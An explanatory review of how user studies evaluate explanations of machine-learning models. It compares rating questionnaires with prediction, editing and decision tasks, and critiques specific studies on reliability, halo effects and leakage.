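# How to test model explanations on people: ratings compared with tasks such as predicting, editing and explaining

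## What a user study of explanations tries to measure

Explainable AI is the part of machine-learning research that tries to show people why a model gave a particular output. A modern model computes its outputs from millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can find the reason for an output just by reading those numbers. Researchers therefore show users an explanation of the output, such as highlighted words, a similar example or a written reason. An explanation only works if somebody can use it, so some researchers run user studies, in which people see a model's outputs and explanations and then either judge the explanations or try to do something with them. These studies can measure what people think of an explanation or what they can do with it, and measuring one doesn't establish the other.

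### Kinds of explanation

The most common kind of explanation is the feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. A text of *n* words gets *n* scores, which the user usually sees as highlights, stronger where the score is higher. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024) found feature attributions in 44 of the 73 papers they reviewed in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*.

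*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) groups attribution methods by how they compute their scores. LIME belongs to the family that approximates the model with a simpler one. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a linear model to the results, using that model's weights as the scores. Integrated gradients requires access to the model's internals. It measures how sensitive the output is to each word as the input moves in small steps from a blank text to the real one, then adds up the sensitivities.

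A prototype explanation shows the user a known case that the model treats as similar to the present one. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) built a version for text in which the model gives each input the class of its closest stored prototype. A counterfactual explanation shows a changed input that would have received a different output, ideally with as few changes as possible. A self-explanation is a language model's written account of its answer. It may come before the answer, as a chain of thought, or after it, as a post hoc explanation.

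### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked researchers to distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what drives the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output.

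The imaginary system has what Sun calls utility, because it helps users reach their goal. In a user study, users might rate the highlights well and their work would improve, but neither result would reveal that the explanations are false. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not use people's judgments, or their performance on a task done with the model's help, as evidence of faithfulness. They add that a person who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

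Researchers have tried to test faithfulness with a human task called forward simulation, in which users predict the model's output on an input they have not seen it answer. If people can reproduce the model's outputs from the input and the explanation, the explanation must carry some information about the model, but it may simply give the output away, a problem known as leakage. User studies therefore mostly measure what an explanation does for a person, and faithfulness needs a separate check.

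### The parts of a study

Researchers usually have to choose between recruiting many participants and recruiting suitable ones. Kim and colleagues counted 77 user studies in the 73 papers they reviewed. In 33 of these studies, the participants were lay people who would never use the system, and the average number of participants was 165. The 26 studies with expert users, such as doctors or teachers, averaged 24. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) excluded 18 papers from *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* because the participants had no relevant knowledge for the task, as when people without medical training assess a breast cancer prediction.

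A study also needs a control condition, a group or phase in which participants get everything except the explanation. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of 97 papers with user studies. If a study only compares explanations with one another, one will always come out best, but the study can't show whether any of them is better than none. Some researchers add a group that sees random explanations, which helps to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of seeing any explanation at all.

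Many studies of understanding have a training phase and a test phase. In training, participants see inputs, the model's outputs and the explanations. In the test, they see new inputs, often without explanations, so that the explanations cannot leak the model's output. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, participants studied 16 examples without explanations, predicted the model's output on new inputs, studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted again. The change between the two rounds of prediction estimates what the explanations contributed. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) instead used a separate control group, and gave one test example after every two training examples so that participants did not have to remember everything they had learned until the end of the session.

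These two studies also differ in how they compare conditions. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one condition, and researchers compare groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees every condition, and researchers compare each person's results across conditions. The within-subjects design needs fewer people, which helps when the participants are experts who are hard to recruit. But participants may improve with practice or get tired, and researchers can mistake these order effects for effects of the explanation. Rong and colleagues found that about 55% of the studies they surveyed were between-subjects, 30% within-subjects, and 15% a mixture.

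The last part is the outcome measure, the number the study reports. Its name can be ambiguous. "Understanding" can mean a participant's agreement with a statement such as "I understand this decision algorithm", or their accuracy when they predict the algorithm's output. Rong and colleagues call the first subjective understanding and the second objective understanding. Some researchers measure "trust" with a questionnaire, and others infer it from how often participants go along with the model. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, want to reserve "trust" for the attitude and use "reliance" for the behavior. Until that becomes standard, two papers that report a gain in trust may have measured different things.

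### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim divided evaluations by how close each one comes to real use, and later surveys still follow this division.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task with the explanation. If it is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors use it to make diagnoses, or do only part of the job to save time, and the researchers check whether their work improves. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people would have helped.

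Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people but simplifies the task, so researchers can recruit many lay participants cheaply. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's three examples, participants choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change in an input for the model to give a different output. Doshi-Velez and Kim called the last task "counterfactual simulation", but Hase and Bansal later used that name for a task in which the researchers change the input and participants predict the model's new output. It is clearer to call the first of these an editing task and keep "counterfactual simulation" for the second.

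Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure, such as how few features an explanation contains, instead of human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate once human studies have validated the kind of model in question. They also allow it when a method is still immature or an experiment on people would be unethical.

The middle level is the most difficult. It uses proxy tasks, which are artificial tasks that stand in for an explanation's intended use, and a proxy is useful only to the extent that it resembles that use. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that it "maintain the essence of the target application", but they list it as an open problem to determine which features of a real task a simplified one has to keep.

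### One classifier, five tests

Tests of the same explanation can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a booking site uses a classifier to flag fake hotel reviews. Words about the writer's companions or the occasion push the classifier towards "fake", and concrete details of the room push it towards "genuine". It flags this review with 92% confidence: "My husband and I came for our anniversary. Wonderful staff, lovely breakfast, we will be back." The explanation highlights "husband" and "anniversary". Researchers could test that explanation in five ways.

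| Test | What the participant does | What the researchers compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores the highlights from 1 to 7 for how well they explain the flag | Nothing: the score is the result |
| Prediction | Guesses the classifier's output on a new review (forward simulation), or on this review with "My husband and I" changed to "We" (counterfactual simulation) | The classifier's actual output |
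| Editing task | Rewrites the review so that the classifier's confidence falls or its output flips to "genuine" | The classifier's response to the new text |
| Rule description | Says, in words or by choosing from a list, what the classifier bases its flags on | What the researchers know about the classifier |
| Decision task | Decides whether to remove the review, with the flag and the highlights in view | Whether the review really is fake |

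The editing task needs a restriction, or participants could write a different review. In a study with real and fake hotel reviews, Arora and colleagues required edits to preserve the guest's experience of the hotel. Participants could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they couldn't add a complaint about unfriendly staff.

A participant might rate the highlights six out of seven because they look neat and it seems reasonable that someone writing a fake review would invent a husband. The next review praises a hotel extravagantly and mentions no companion. The participant guesses "fake" because gushing sounds fake, but the classifier labels it "genuine". Another participant might find it absurd to suspect a review for mentioning a husband and rate the highlights two out of seven, yet remember them and correctly predict the classifier's next ten outputs.

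Participants who predict a classifier's output well may still fail to change it by editing the input. Suppose the classifier responds to mentions of spouses, which usually appear alongside lavish praise in the test reviews. A participant who believes it responds to praise will predict well for the wrong reason. When asked to edit a review to flip the classifier's output, they will tone down "wonderful" and "lovely", and the classifier's confidence won't change.

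Participants can also succeed at editing when they fail at prediction. A participant may discover that "We" works better than "My husband and I" and still be unable to predict how the classifier will label a review that mentions both a husband and a cramped bathroom. Arora and colleagues favor editing partly because people may learn a few associations between words and outputs without grasping how the model combines them, and they get credit for that partial knowledge in an editing task. But a participant can make a successful edit and still misunderstand the rule. They might conclude, for example, that the word "My" caused the original prediction.

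Someone else may correctly say that companions and occasions count toward one answer and room details toward the other. They may still make the wrong prediction for the review that mentions the husband and the bathroom, because they don't know how much each cue counts.

The decision task differs from the others because the researchers compare the participant's answer with the truth about the review, which the classifier may get wrong. A participant could predict, edit and describe the classifier without a mistake and still remove an honest review by a couple who really were celebrating their anniversary. A participant who understands nothing about the classifier could follow it every time and be right exactly as often as it is. On the reviews that Arora and colleagues used, this would work fairly well, since their two classifiers were right 88% and 90% of the time, compared with an estimated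 60% for people. But the participant would also accept the model's advice when it is wrong, which is called overreliance.

All five tests are human-grounded when run with crowd workers. The decision task would become application-grounded if the site's own moderators did it on their real queue. But the real task depends on who needs the explanation. An auditor who has to report what the classifier reacts to must describe its rule, so deciding on single reviews would only be a proxy for the auditor's job.

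### How common each kind of test is

Most papers on explanations include no test with people, though estimates of how many do vary widely. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject and could confirm a human study in 128 of them, or 0.7%. They looked for human studies only among papers whose titles or abstracts contained suitable phrases, such as "user" next to "test", so their figure is probably much too low. Nauta and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, read the main text of 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method at major conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found a user study in 22% of the papers, and 23% of those studies involved domain experts, or about one in twenty of the 312 papers. A third of the papers offered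 only anecdotal evidence. The 22% figure is more believable for conference papers of that period, but it is weak evidence about later years.

Papers that do test explanations with people commonly collect ratings. Kim and colleagues found that 46 of their 77 studies measured trust in the system, 31 understanding of it, 22 satisfaction with the explanation, and only 20 performance on a task. They warn that their search terms included "trust" and "understandable", which inflates the first two figures. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites earlier reviews that also found heavy use of questionnaires about satisfaction, trust and confidence. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes simple satisfaction questionnaires as still frequent but gives no count. Suh and colleagues report that many of the evaluations they read amounted to asking "Do you think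 this is explainable – yes or no?"

In the survey by Rong and colleagues, objective tests of understanding were at least as common as subjective measures. Of the 97 papers, 25 measured objective understanding, 22 subjective understanding, 31 trust, and 20 the joint performance of people and AI on decisions. These figures do not give a clean ratio of ratings to tasks, because trust there includes observed agreement with the model as well as questionnaires. Researchers who set tasks often collect ratings as well. Raees and Papangelis selected 22 studies because the studies measured reliance through behavior, and 20 of those also used subjective measures. Measuring understanding both ways is less common, and only nine of the 97 papers in Rong and colleagues' survey did so. A study has to do both to show whether people who feel they understand a model can also predict what it will do.

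## The case for asking users to rate explanations

It is worth measuring whether people feel they understand an explanation, even before checking whether they actually do, because people can ignore explanations they dislike. If the moderators at the booking site find the highlights confusing and stop looking at them after a week, the highlights can no longer improve their decisions, however well they worked in an experiment where participants had to read them. A developer who asked the moderators to rate the highlights might foresee this.

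Some people want an explanation only for the feeling of having understood. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists the questions that lead people to seek an explanation and what they hope to get from the answer. People who ask what to do when the system gets something wrong hope to avoid mistakes, and a task is the natural way to test whether they can. But those who ask how the system works hope for the satisfaction of understanding it, and only they can report whether they got it. A guest whose review the site removed may want only a reason they can follow.

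Hoffman and colleagues also hypothesize that a satisfying explanation helps users form a good mental model (their own understanding of the system), which in turn helps them trust the system appropriately and perform well with it. Whether higher ratings go with better performance is a separate empirical question.

Ratings are also cheap to collect, since researchers don't need a correct answer to compare them with or access to a running model. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, collected rankings of 120 explanations from 12 people, who each earned £3 for about 20 minutes' work, or £36 in all. Researchers can also ask the same questions about a heat map, a bar chart or a paragraph of text, whereas an editing task makes little sense for a chart of a model's overall behavior.

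People can rate an explanation of a task they couldn't do themselves. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, studied explanations of how to calculate clinical values from patient notes. They asked for ratings largely because many participants lacked the medical expertise to use the explanations.

Finally, some qualities of an explanation depend on the person reading it. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected 12 criteria for good explanations from earlier research. They recommend asking users about three of them: whether the explanation fits what the user already knows, whether it tells them anything new, and whether it suits their needs and preferences. A participant's accuracy on a task would reveal little about these.

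### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Many researchers write their own rating questions, which makes their results hard to compare. Hoffman and colleagues proposed a standard questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. They define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system, and they distinguish it from the "goodness" of an explanation. An independent researcher can judge goodness just by reading the explanation, using a yes-or-no checklist that Hoffman and colleagues provide, but only someone who has worked with the system can report satisfaction. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) also says that researchers have to assess satisfaction while a user is trying to understand a system or get something done.

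The scale has eight statements, and users rate their agreement with each from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). One reads, "From the explanation, I understand how the [software, algorithm, tool] works." Two others are that the explanation "has sufficient detail" and that it "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool. The rest are that the explanation is satisfying, seems complete, is useful to the user's goals, shows how to use the tool, and shows how accurate the tool is.

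Hoffman and colleagues first asked 35 people at a meeting of researchers funded by DARPA, the US defense research agency, to judge whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. A statement about irrelevant details confused many of the judges, so they dropped it. They summarized the judgments with a content validity ratio, which here is the share of judges who called a statement essential or useful, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The average ratio was between 0.43 and 0.60, depending on the judges' profession, so some groups fell below 0.50, the usual minimum that Hoffman and colleagues cite.

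The next check was reliability, which is how consistent the answers are. If eight statements all measure satisfaction, people who agree with one should tend to agree with the others. The usual statistic for this is Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form it depends on the number of statements, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if its statements are loosely related. Eight statements with an average correlation of only 0.43 give an alpha of 0.86, the same as two statements with a correlation of 0.75. Researchers usually accept an alpha above 0.70. Hoffman and colleagues report 0.86, but they report it alongside the judgments from the DARPA meeting, so it may describe how consistently experts judged the statements rather than how consistently users answer them.

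A reliable scale can still measure the wrong thing, so Hoffman and colleagues also tested whether users scored good explanations above bad ones. Experts wrote good explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. The researchers wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at one institute, gave the good explanations an average total score of 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .08).

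Hoffman and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the scale is valid. The statements are sensible, but the volunteers were few and none of the explanations was about a machine-learning model. The researchers also planted the errors in explanations of familiar technology, where readers have some chance of noticing them, whereas people reading a false explanation of a neural network usually have none.

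### Why one person's 4 is not another's

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale uses Likert items, which are statements that people agree or disagree with on a numbered scale. People use the numbers differently. One participant gives a 4 to any acceptable explanation, while another gives it only to excellent ones. In a between-subjects study, a group that by chance has more generous raters will seem more satisfied.

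A within-subjects design avoids this problem. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, used one to study charts that explain models. Such charts can be hard to read, so they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write an explanation of each one. They showed 128 people seven charts, on subjects from credit risk to circuit board defects, once with the written explanation and once without, and used each order half the time. After each chart, participants rated how much they agreed with "I understand how the model works" and with a statement that they trusted the model's prediction.

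The analysis can be written in simplified form as:

rating = β₀ + β₁ × explanation + *u* + error

Here "explanation" is 1 if the participant saw the text and 0 if they did not, so β₁ is the effect of adding the text. The term *u* is the participant's own baseline, which is higher for more generous raters. The full version also allows for differences between charts and the order in which participants saw them.

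Perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points, from 3.61 to 3.96 (95% confidence interval for the gain 0.27 to 0.43), and trust rose by 0.26. Perceived understanding improved for all seven charts. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every attention check, but the gains among them were slightly larger. In an earlier run with 63 other people and texts by an older model, GPT-4o, perceived understanding rose by 0.43.

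Calculating an average like 3.96 assumes that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 4 to 5, and nobody knows whether participants see the steps as equal. The result doesn't depend on this assumption, though. The median rating was 4 with and without the text, but the middle half of the ratings rose from between 3 and 4 to between 4 and 5.

The study is good evidence that people feel they understand more when a written explanation accompanies a chart. It is weaker evidence about why, because no group saw a text of similar length that explained nothing, and some of the texts included favorable information about the system. Participants given the text for the circuit-board chart read that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That chart had the largest gain in perceived understanding, 0.53 points, and participants may have been responding partly to the reported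 improvement in accuracy.

Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could produce an illusion of understanding, and they call for comprehension checks and measures of reliance. The rise in trust is also not clearly an improvement. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* holds that an explanation should raise trust only where the system deserves it, and a trust rating doesn't show whether it does. Hoffman and colleagues say that some questions about trust suit people who have used a system for a while, but the participants in Truss and colleagues' study had only looked at charts.

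### Whether different questions measure different things

Researchers can also show participants two explanations side by side and ask which is better, so that each participant applies their own standard to both. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare two ways of explaining why a classifier had labeled a product review fake or genuine. One highlighted words, and the other gave a written list of reasons, such as contradictions in the reviewer's story. ChatGPT produced the list from a template based on interviews with ten people about how they spot fake reviews.

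The 166 participants each compared the two explanations for each of six reviews. For every question, they chose one of five answers, from "much better" for one explanation to "much better" for the other. Naveed and colleagues coded the answers from −2 to 2, using positive numbers for answers that favored the written explanation.

| Dimension | Average preference for the written explanation |
|---|---|
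| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Decision support | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Cognitive load (less effort) | 0.83 |

This probably isn't success on six separate counts, because participants seem to have given the same answer to five differently worded questions. Naveed and colleagues tested discriminant validity, which is whether questions meant to measure different things do so. (Hoffman and colleagues use the same term for telling good explanations from bad ones.) In a common test, the correlation between two dimensions must be lower than a figure for how well each one accounts for the answers to its own questions. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, above their limits of 0.87 and 0.84. Trust and decision support correlated at 0.96. Reliability was fine, with alphas from 0.71 to 0.88, so participants were answering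 consistently.

Naveed and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every specific judgment. Only cognitive load was less strongly correlated with the other dimensions, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.35. The data therefore support the conclusions that participants strongly preferred the written explanations overall and found that they took less effort to understand. The ranking of the other five dimensions means little, as Naveed and colleagues warn.

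The ratings also can't show that participants learned how the classifier works. Naveed and colleagues designed the written explanations to match people's own reasoning about fake reviews, not the classifier's, and the highlights came from a different classifier. Yet one of the statements participants rated for the understandability score was that the explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. The high score illustrates why Jacovi and Goldberg warned against treating people's judgments as evidence of faithfulness.

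Halo effects also make it hard to find out what causes satisfaction. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reports that people are more satisfied with counterfactual explanations they rate as feasible, trustworthy and complete, while complexity is largely unrelated to satisfaction. A designer could reasonably conclude that extra detail need not put users off. It is less safe to conclude that making an explanation seem trustworthy will make it satisfying, because people who like an explanation may rate it as trustworthy for that reason. Similarly, in Truss and colleagues' analysis of charts, the rise in perceived understanding accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point rise in trust, but a good general impression could have raised both.

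The problem is worse when a trust questionnaire includes statements about understanding. One that Hoffman and colleagues reviewed includes "I know what will happen the next time I use the system", and someone who agrees with that gets a higher score for trust.

### Rankings, agreement and chance

When there are more than two explanations, researchers can ask participants to rank them. This prevents participants from giving every explanation the same score, but it doesn't show whether any of them is good, since the best of three poor explanations still ranks first.

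Sun and colleagues used rankings in their fact-checking study, presented at a major language-technology conference in July 2026. Their method, CLUE, finds passages in the evidence that conflict or agree, and uses them to explain why a model is uncertain about a claim. Participants ranked three explanations of each verdict on five criteria, including helpfulness and overall quality. Two came from versions of CLUE, and the third from the same language model without CLUE's guidance. The explanations had neutral labels and appeared in random order.

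Participants ranked three explanations, two of them from CLUE, so a CLUE explanation would come first about 67% of the time if they ranked at random. One came first between 67% and 78% of the time, depending on the criterion and the set of claims, and Sun and colleagues conclude that people consistently preferred CLUE. The figure was 68% for overall quality and higher for the other criteria, reaching 76% for avoiding redundancy. The average ranks for overall quality were also close, at 1.91 and 1.93 for the two CLUE versions and 1.97 for the baseline. Comparing each version with the baseline separately would have been fairer, because random ranking would then put each first half the time.

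The participants also disagreed with one another. Sun and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking and close to 0 when the rankings have nothing in common. Of their 20 values, 18 were below 0.16. They attribute this to the difficulty of the task and differences in how people perceived the information. The disagreement may also reflect real differences in what people want from an explanation, but then an average preference describes hardly anyone. The study gives some evidence that CLUE's explanations are less repetitive and more helpful, but almost none that people prefer them overall.

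Pal and colleagues found much clearer preferences. They asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to judge models' chains of thought, also called reasoning traces. In two of the four set-ups, a single model wrote the trace. In the other two, a pair of models proposed candidates for each sentence, and a third model picked the one that was least surprising given its own predictions. Participants rated each trace from 1 to 5 for clarity, for how easily the answer followed, and for their confidence that they had understood it. They also ranked the traces from most to least understandable.

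The best combination scored 1.58 points higher for clarity than the weaker single model and 0.41 points higher than the stronger one. Pal and colleagues also gave the traces to other models, and people tended to like the set-ups whose traces led those models to agree on an answer. The researchers advise caution about this link because it is based on only four set-ups.

These ratings are a reasonable guide to which traces a technically trained reader will find clear, but a poor guide to which traces are right. The other models sometimes agreed on a wrong answer after reading the same trace, and many of the participants didn't have the expertise to notice a mistake in a medical calculation. Participants could be just as confident that they had understood the reasoning when a clear trace contained an error.

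### "Better" for what purpose?

Liao and colleagues object to studies that ask participants which explanation is "better" without giving them a goal, because the word then has no fixed meaning. A moderator with a long queue might call a short explanation better, while an auditor might choose a complete one. If a researcher pools their answers, the result depends on how many moderators and auditors took part.

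Liao and colleagues support this with two surveys, in which they asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investing experience to rate how important each of their 12 criteria would be for particular purposes. For someone finding out what a system can do, ease of understanding averaged 4.24 out of 5 and completeness 3.45. For someone auditing the system, ease of understanding averaged 3.60 and completeness 4.28. The respondents were only imagining these situations and might have answered differently after doing the work. Still, a single rating of "quality" seems unlikely to serve both users.

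This is a good objection to vague questions, but researchers can avoid it by telling participants what the explanation is for and asking them to rate how well it suits that purpose. Liao and colleagues themselves used ratings to find out what different users need. Naveed and colleagues specified in advance that their explanations should help ordinary shoppers judge quickly whether to believe a review. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale includes a statement about usefulness to the user's goals. A purpose can also justify leaving out a measure. *Beyond Satisfaction* concentrates on satisfaction and comprehension because its explanations were not meant to improve the joint performance of people and AI.

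Stating a goal makes the question clear, but participants may still not know the answer. In the study by Naveed and colleagues, participants judged which explanation "helped me make a better decision", but the researchers did not score their decisions. To answer accurately, participants needed to know what they would have decided with the other explanation and whether that decision would have been right. They were much better placed to say which explanation took more effort to read. The case for ratings is strongest for questions like this, where the user has direct access to the answer and the researcher does not.

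## The case for testing whether users can predict the model

People are often wrong about how well they understand something. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, cite a 2002 experiment in which psychologists asked people to explain everyday objects with diagrams and found that they had consistently overestimated their understanding. A user who rates an explanation of a model may be making the same mistake, and the rating won't show it. If the user instead predicts what the model will do, the researcher can check the prediction against what the model does.

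The argument for this kind of test is that someone who understands a model should be able to say what it will do with a new input. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes the user's job as learning to "predict the predictor". Users study explanations of past outputs to work out the model's rules. If they get the rules right, they can apply them to inputs they haven't seen. They are scored on their predictions, whether or not they like the explanations.

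Speith and colleagues review philosophical accounts in which a person who understands something can make predictions about it, say what would have happened in other circumstances, or draw conclusions about similar cases.

Prediction tests are also practical because researchers can always get the correct answer by running the model. They can use the test even when nobody knows the truth about the input, and with almost any kind of explanation. Being able to predict the model is sometimes useful in itself. A moderator at the booking site who can tell which honest reviews the classifier will flag knows where to look for its mistakes.

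### Forward and counterfactual simulation

To do well at forward simulation, users have to apply something general they learned from the examples to a new input. Counterfactual simulation, where they already know the model's output on the original input, tests more local knowledge of which parts of that input mattered.

In both tests, an answer is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a bird classifier, scores this separately from whether participants picked the right species. A participant can recognize the bird and still fail to predict that the classifier will get it wrong.

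The basic measure is a difference:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

If users predict 60% of outputs correctly without explanations and 68% with them, the gain is 8 points. Subtracting the baseline accuracy matters because people can often predict a model fairly well without explanations. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, where guessing would give 50%, participants averaged 63% on text and 71% on tables of data before seeing any explanations. Colin and colleagues instead divide the two accuracies, which here gives 68/60, or about 1.13. A score above 1 means the explanations helped.

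### Leakage

An explanation can help users predict a model more accurately without teaching them anything about it. The LIME explanations that Hase and Bansal showed participants included the model's predicted output along with the scores for individual words, so anyone who had the explanation for a test input could read off the answer. Colin and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which a feature attribution encodes only the model's output, so users would predict the model perfectly without understanding how it works.

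Written explanations leak the model's answer in a more ordinary way. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, give the example of a question about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The choices were passing out, death and exhaustion, and a model's explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." A reader can guess the model's choice from that explanation and the list of choices alone. Hase and colleagues estimated that explanations written by people give away the answer about 85% of the time in one collection of commonsense questions, and about 97% of the time in a collection about how two sentences relate. They don't consider this a fault, since a good reason for an answer will usually point to that answer. But it makes users' raw accuracy at predicting the model a poor measure of what they learned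 from the explanation.

The usual remedy is to withhold explanations at test time. Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of forward simulation didn't do this, so participants had the explanation for the same input whose output they were predicting. In counterfactual simulation, participants can still see the explanation while they predict, because it is for the original input, whose output they already know.

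Hase and colleagues proposed a different remedy for cases where the reader does see the explanation. They sort the examples by whether a reader could guess the output from the explanation alone, calculate the gain in each group, and average the two:

adjusted score = ½ × (gain on leaking examples + gain on non-leaking examples)

Giving the groups equal weight stops the leaking examples from dominating just because there are more of them. This can change which explanations look best. On the commonsense questions, one model's explanations led to 92% accuracy and those written by people to 90%. After the adjustment, the model's explanations showed no gain (−1.3 points), while the human ones showed a gain of 14.7 points. In these tests a language model took the reader's place, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such models can bypass the explanations.

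### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal set out to measure what explanations add to people's predictions of a model's output, without leakage and with a proper comparison. They used two classifiers. One labeled excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative and was right 81% of the time. The other used tabular data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year and was right 83% of the time.

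The experiment compared five explanation methods, including LIME and the prototype method described earlier. The third, Anchor, gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model's output will very probably stay the same. The fourth, the decision boundary method, shows a series of small edits that ends with a different output. The fifth, Composite, combined the other four.

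The forward test had four phases. Participants studied 16 examples, predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, studied the examples again with explanations added, and then predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The examples included the correct labels as well as the model's outputs, and participants couldn't look back at them while predicting.

The counterfactual test had two rounds of prediction and no separate study phase. Participants saw an input, its correct label and the model's output, and predicted the model's output for a version of the input with a few words or values changed. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original output.

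The classifiers were usually right, so participants could have predicted their outputs well just by judging whether each review was positive or negative. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of correct positive, incorrect positive, correct negative and incorrect negative outputs, so that someone who always guessed the true label would be right only half the time. In the counterfactual test, each changed input had a 50% chance of keeping the original output, so always repeating that output would also be right about half the time. A screening test checked that participants understood this.

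The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal excluded three of them, two for low screening scores and one for finishing implausibly fast. Ten took a second test with different data and a different method, which brought the total to 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

The table gives each method's gain in percentage points, with the margin of its 95% confidence interval. The text and tabular columns combine forward and counterfactual tests, and the last two columns split the same responses by type of test.

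| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

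Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero. LIME helped on tabular data by between 2 and 20 points, and Prototype helped in counterfactual tests by between 1 and 18. Both results could still be due to chance, because about one result in 20 will look significant even when there is no effect, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

The other 18 results are inconclusive and don't show that the explanations failed. On text, for example, the Composite method might have lowered accuracy by as much as 7 points or raised it by as much as 15. With 39 tests spread over ten combinations of method and data, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects.

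Some participants also said that in the forward test they struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples once they had to make predictions, so they could have forgotten an informative explanation by the time they needed it. This may be why Prototype did well only in the counterfactual test, where participants had the explanation beside the input. Hase and Bansal suggest that some explanations may help only when people can see them alongside the input.

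Colin and colleagues also point out that everyone made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so participants may have improved through practice. The forward results don't suggest a large practice effect, since accuracy fell slightly with three of the five methods. In the counterfactual test, though, accuracy rose with all five, which could be because explanations help more in this test or because people do better on their second attempt. A practice effect of a few points would be enough to make Prototype's gain uncertain.

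One item shows how an explanation can help. The classifier labeled the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. It also gave that label to a changed version in which "sucks" had become "bothers", among other edits. LIME had given "funny" and "moment" positive scores large enough to outweigh "sucks". A participant could see that the positive words were still there and that the main negative word had only been replaced by a similar one. With LIME or Prototype explanations, five of six responses were correct, up from three of six.

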